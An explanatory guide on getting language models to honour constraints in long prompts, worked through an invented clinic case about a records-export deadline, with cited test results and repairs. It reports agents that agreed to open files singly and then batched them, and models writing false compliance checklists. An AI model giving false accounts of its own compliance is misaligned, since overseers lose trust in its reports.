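In February and March 2025, the Google researchers tried this in 70 comparisons, using seven models and several sets of questions. When the models answered without reasoning, repetition clearly helped in 47 comparisons and clearly hurt in none. At the threshold they used, chance would produce about seven clear differences in 70 tests, split between gains and losses, so it can't explain this result. The largest gain was on a task that asked for the 25th name in a list of 50, where Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length didn't help,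 so the gain came from the repeated content.

When the models reasoned step by step, repetition helped in five of 28 comparisons, hurt in one and made no clear difference in the other 22. Chance alone would produce about three clear differences, so this is very weak evidence of a gain. The researchers expected this result because models often begin their reasoning by restating parts of the request. This limits the value of repetition today, because users can't turn reasoning off in several of the newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

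Repetition didn't lengthen the answers, and it slowed only the Claude models, on very long prompts. But it doubles the input, which adds 20,000 tokens to each of the clinic's requests, and both copies must fit in the context window. Repeating only the question adds fewer tokens, but *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that this neither helped nor hurt on three sets of reading questions. If the manager's model reasons, she should try copying the licence sentence before copying the plan.

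### Making the constraint a required field

The manager can also require the model to fill in four fields before it writes the schedule: the last day anyone can read the old records, the exact sentence in the plan that sets this date, the day the export starts and the day it ends. This repeats the licence date in the context just before the model needs it.

The fields have to come before the schedule, because text that comes after it can't influence it. A line at the end such as "Deadline respected: yes" is also poor evidence that the schedule meets the deadline, as the false checklists in Kruthof's experiment showed.

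Developers recommend versions of this method. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* includes a sample prompt for inputs of more than about 10,000 tokens, with instructions to outline the relevant sections and restate the user's constraints before answering. Anthropic recommends asking the model to quote relevant passages before it answers. Neither company's current advice includes a figure for the gain. In an older test of Claude 2, Anthropic raised the score on questions about long documents from 0.939 to 0.961 by using example questions and extracted quotations. That is 36% fewer errors, but the examples and the quotations both contributed.

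A model can fill in a field without using it. In Lavrenko's experiment, about nine in ten responses completed all eight sections, including one for reconsidering the answer, yet the models answered no more questions correctly than without the instruction. The manager should judge this repair by the export date, not by how well the model fills in the fields.

Software can force a model to include every field, a feature that Anthropic calls structured outputs. This guarantees the form of the response, but the model can still enter the wrong date. A field that always requires a date may lead the model to invent one, so the field must also accept "no limit found". A simple search can confirm that the quoted sentence is in the plan.

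### Giving a second model only the rule and the draft

A reviewer can be more reliable than the writer because it has much less to read. The manager starts a new session with the licence condition and the finished schedule, and asks whether every part of the export ends by 30 June. The preparation phase may still appear in the schedule, but the reviewer doesn't have to plan around it or search 30 pages for a limit.

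Anthropic describes a common form of this, in which one request produces a draft, another reviews it against stated criteria and a third revises it. Anthropic doesn't report how much the review helps. The best measurements come from Kruthof's test, in which a second model named the broken constraints. This feedback clearly helped only one of four models.

The reviewer reads only a 400-token schedule and a short instruction, which together are a few percent of the original input. If the first model misses the deadline in 67% of schedules and the reviewer catches nine misses in ten, about 7% of schedules will still be wrong even if every revision succeeds. The reviewer might also reject good schedules, so the manager needs to test it on both good and bad ones.

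She should remove any statement that the schedule meets all deadlines, because the reviewer may accept it without checking. She should also ask for the line that shows the export date instead of a yes or no. The reviewer can't catch violations of a rule it wasn't given, so this method depends on a complete list of decisive constraints.

Some rules concern how the model does the work, and the finished text may not show whether it followed them. In *The Compliance Gap*, nine people read only the output of agents that had been told to open files one at a time. They didn't identify any of the 15 sessions in which the agent had followed the instruction. A reviewer needs the log of the agent's actions to check that kind of rule.

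### Steering attention towards marked text

With an open-weight model, whose internal numbers anyone can download and change, developers can intervene in the attention calculation itself. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, introduced a method called PASTA. The user marks a passage, and in a chosen set of attention heads the software multiplies the weight of every other token by a small number α. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. If the passage had a share *m* of a head's attention, its new share is

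$$m'=\frac{m}{m+\alpha(1-m)}$$

With α = 0.01, a passage's share of the attention rises from 1% to about 50%. PASTA improved the accuracy of LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023, by an average of 22%.

Choosing the heads takes many trial runs. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, avoid this step by steering every head. Their method adjusts the attention scores as the model writes so that the marked text gets at least a set share of the attention. They report better instruction following across models of several sizes. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) treats such methods as variants of one operation, a change to the scores before the softmax, and analyses when it helps and what its drawbacks are.

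Under the formula, raising the marked passage's share of attention from 1% to 50% cuts the share for the rest of the context from 99% to 50%, so the model may make less use of the other facts that the schedule needs. More attention to the licence sentence also may not increase its influence on the export date.

The clinic can't do this with a commercial model. Even with an open one, someone has to find the licence sentence before marking it, and by then it's easier to copy it into the request. Attention steering makes more sense for a company that runs its own model and applies the same few rules to thousands of requests. *It Is Not About What You Say* (2024) compares it with putting asterisks, quotation marks or tags around the passage, which is simpler and can be done with any model.

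### When a program should enforce the rule

If a program can check a rule exactly, the manager doesn't have to rely on the model to follow it. A program can check a date limit just by comparing two dates, and a spending cap just by adding up the spending. Other rules depend on what words mean or on which of two harms is worse, and the most a program can do with those is send the case to a person.

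| Rule | What a program can do | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The export ends by 30 June | Reject any later date | Nothing, if every export task has a label |
| No payment above $100 | Block the payment | Whether two payments of $60 are really one purchase |
| The supplier has confirmed the date in writing | Check that a letter is on file | Whether the letter actually confirms it |
| The move must not endanger patients | Very little | Almost everything |

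A check has to run before the harm it is meant to prevent, so a program should test the schedule before anyone can publish it. A report sent every Monday may come too late to protect the records. When the program rejects a schedule, it should return the broken rule and the date that violates it, since general feedback rarely helped the models in Kawada's puzzles.

For agents, it's often simpler to remove the ability to break the rule. In *The Compliance Gap*, agents agreed to open files one by one but then processed them in a batch. Removing the tools that allowed batch processing raised compliance from 0% to about 75%. The size of the increase is uncertain because one of the paper's tables gives the new rate as 100%.

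Anthropic makes the same distinction in its advice on payments. It offers a paragraph of instructions for agents that handle money, but warns that the paragraph "guides Claude and doesn't enforce anything". If an agent must never pay, Anthropic recommends giving it a tool that can queue a payment for a person to release, and no tool that can send money.

An exact check can still test the wrong thing. If the schedule has a row called "Transfer of remaining files" on 3 July, a program that looks for the word "export" will miss it. The program will also keep rejecting good schedules if the supplier extends the licence and nobody updates the date stored in it. Someone has to be responsible for that date, just as someone has to be responsible for the date in the plan.

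### How many runs to trust

To test a repair, the manager reruns the original task in fresh sessions with the same model and settings. She then runs a control version in which the constraint doesn't apply. To make it, she either deletes the licence sentence or changes the licence's end date to 31 December, and does the same to every copy the repair added. If the export still moves into June when nothing requires it, the repair has only made the model cautious.

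A run of successes proves less than it seems to. If a repaired model breaks the rule with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no violation in *n* independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| Runs without a violation | True rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
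| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For the clinic's plan, 300 runs use about six million input tokens. That may be reasonable for a system that writes a schedule every day, but for a single schedule, reading the export date takes less work.

The formula assumes that the manager tests one repair. If she tries several and keeps the first to pass 30 runs, that repair may have passed by luck. A repair that still fails 5% of the time has a 21% chance of passing 30 runs. If she tries five such repairs, the chance that at least one passes is about 70%. She therefore has to test the repair she keeps again on new runs.

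The result also applies only to this plan and this model. Before using the repair on other plans, she should test it on several that have different decisive constraints. If she has combined several repairs, she can remove one group of instructions at a time and repeat the same tests, as OpenAI advises for simplifying prompts.

### The clinic's diagnosis and repair

Here is how the invented case ends. The manager's tests gave these results:

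| Test | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Search of the saved request | The licence sentence is there word for word | The text wasn't missing |
| Three questions, 50 runs each | At least 46 right answers to each, for the right reason | The model can find and apply the condition when asked |
| Six versions of the plan, 50 runs each | Between 15 and 20 exports in time for every version | Position and length have little effect |
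| Recall and schedule, 100 sessions | 92 correct restatements, but only 33 exports in time | The model can repeat the condition but seldom acts on it |
| Removal of the preparation phase | The licence sentence's salience rises from 3 to 36 points | The preparation phase outweighs it |
| Reasoning in the 61 failures after correct recall | 44 never mention the licence | The model usually overlooks the condition |

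The most likely cause is that the model schedules the export after the preparation because projects usually go in that order, and nothing at the export step mentions the licence. The clinic needs the preparation phase, so the manager can't delete it. She tries four repairs instead and runs each version 50 times. In the control, the licence lasts until 31 December, so July is a sensible time for the export.

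| Version | Export by 30 June, licence ends 30 June | Export by 30 June, licence ends 31 December |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 17 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| "Check all constraints first" | 36 of 50 | 33 of 50 |
| Licence sentence copied to the end of the request | 41 of 50 | 16 of 50 |
| Limit stated at the export step | 44 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Limit at the export step, plus the required fields | 50 of 50 | 16 of 50 |

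The general instruction moves the export into June almost as often in the control, where the licence lasts until December, so the model isn't responding to the date. Without the control, this repair would look like a partial success. The other three repairs hardly change the control schedules. The last one does best, but after 50 successes its failure rate could still be about 6%.

She then tests that repair on 300 new runs, and 298 schedules meet the deadline. The other two finish the main export in June but put "export of late entries" on 2 July. With two failures in 300, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2%, which is too high when a failure means losing patient records. So she adds a program that checks every task that reads the old system, whatever its name, and blocks the schedule if any of those tasks is dated after 30 June.

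The schedule the manager finally accepts sets the export of the records for 22 to 26 June. That leaves 29 and 30 June, both working days, to compare the copies with the originals while the old system can still open them. To make room, the model has moved a week of staff training to July. The program can't check whether staff can safely start on the new system with less training, so the manager asks the head nurse before approving the schedule.
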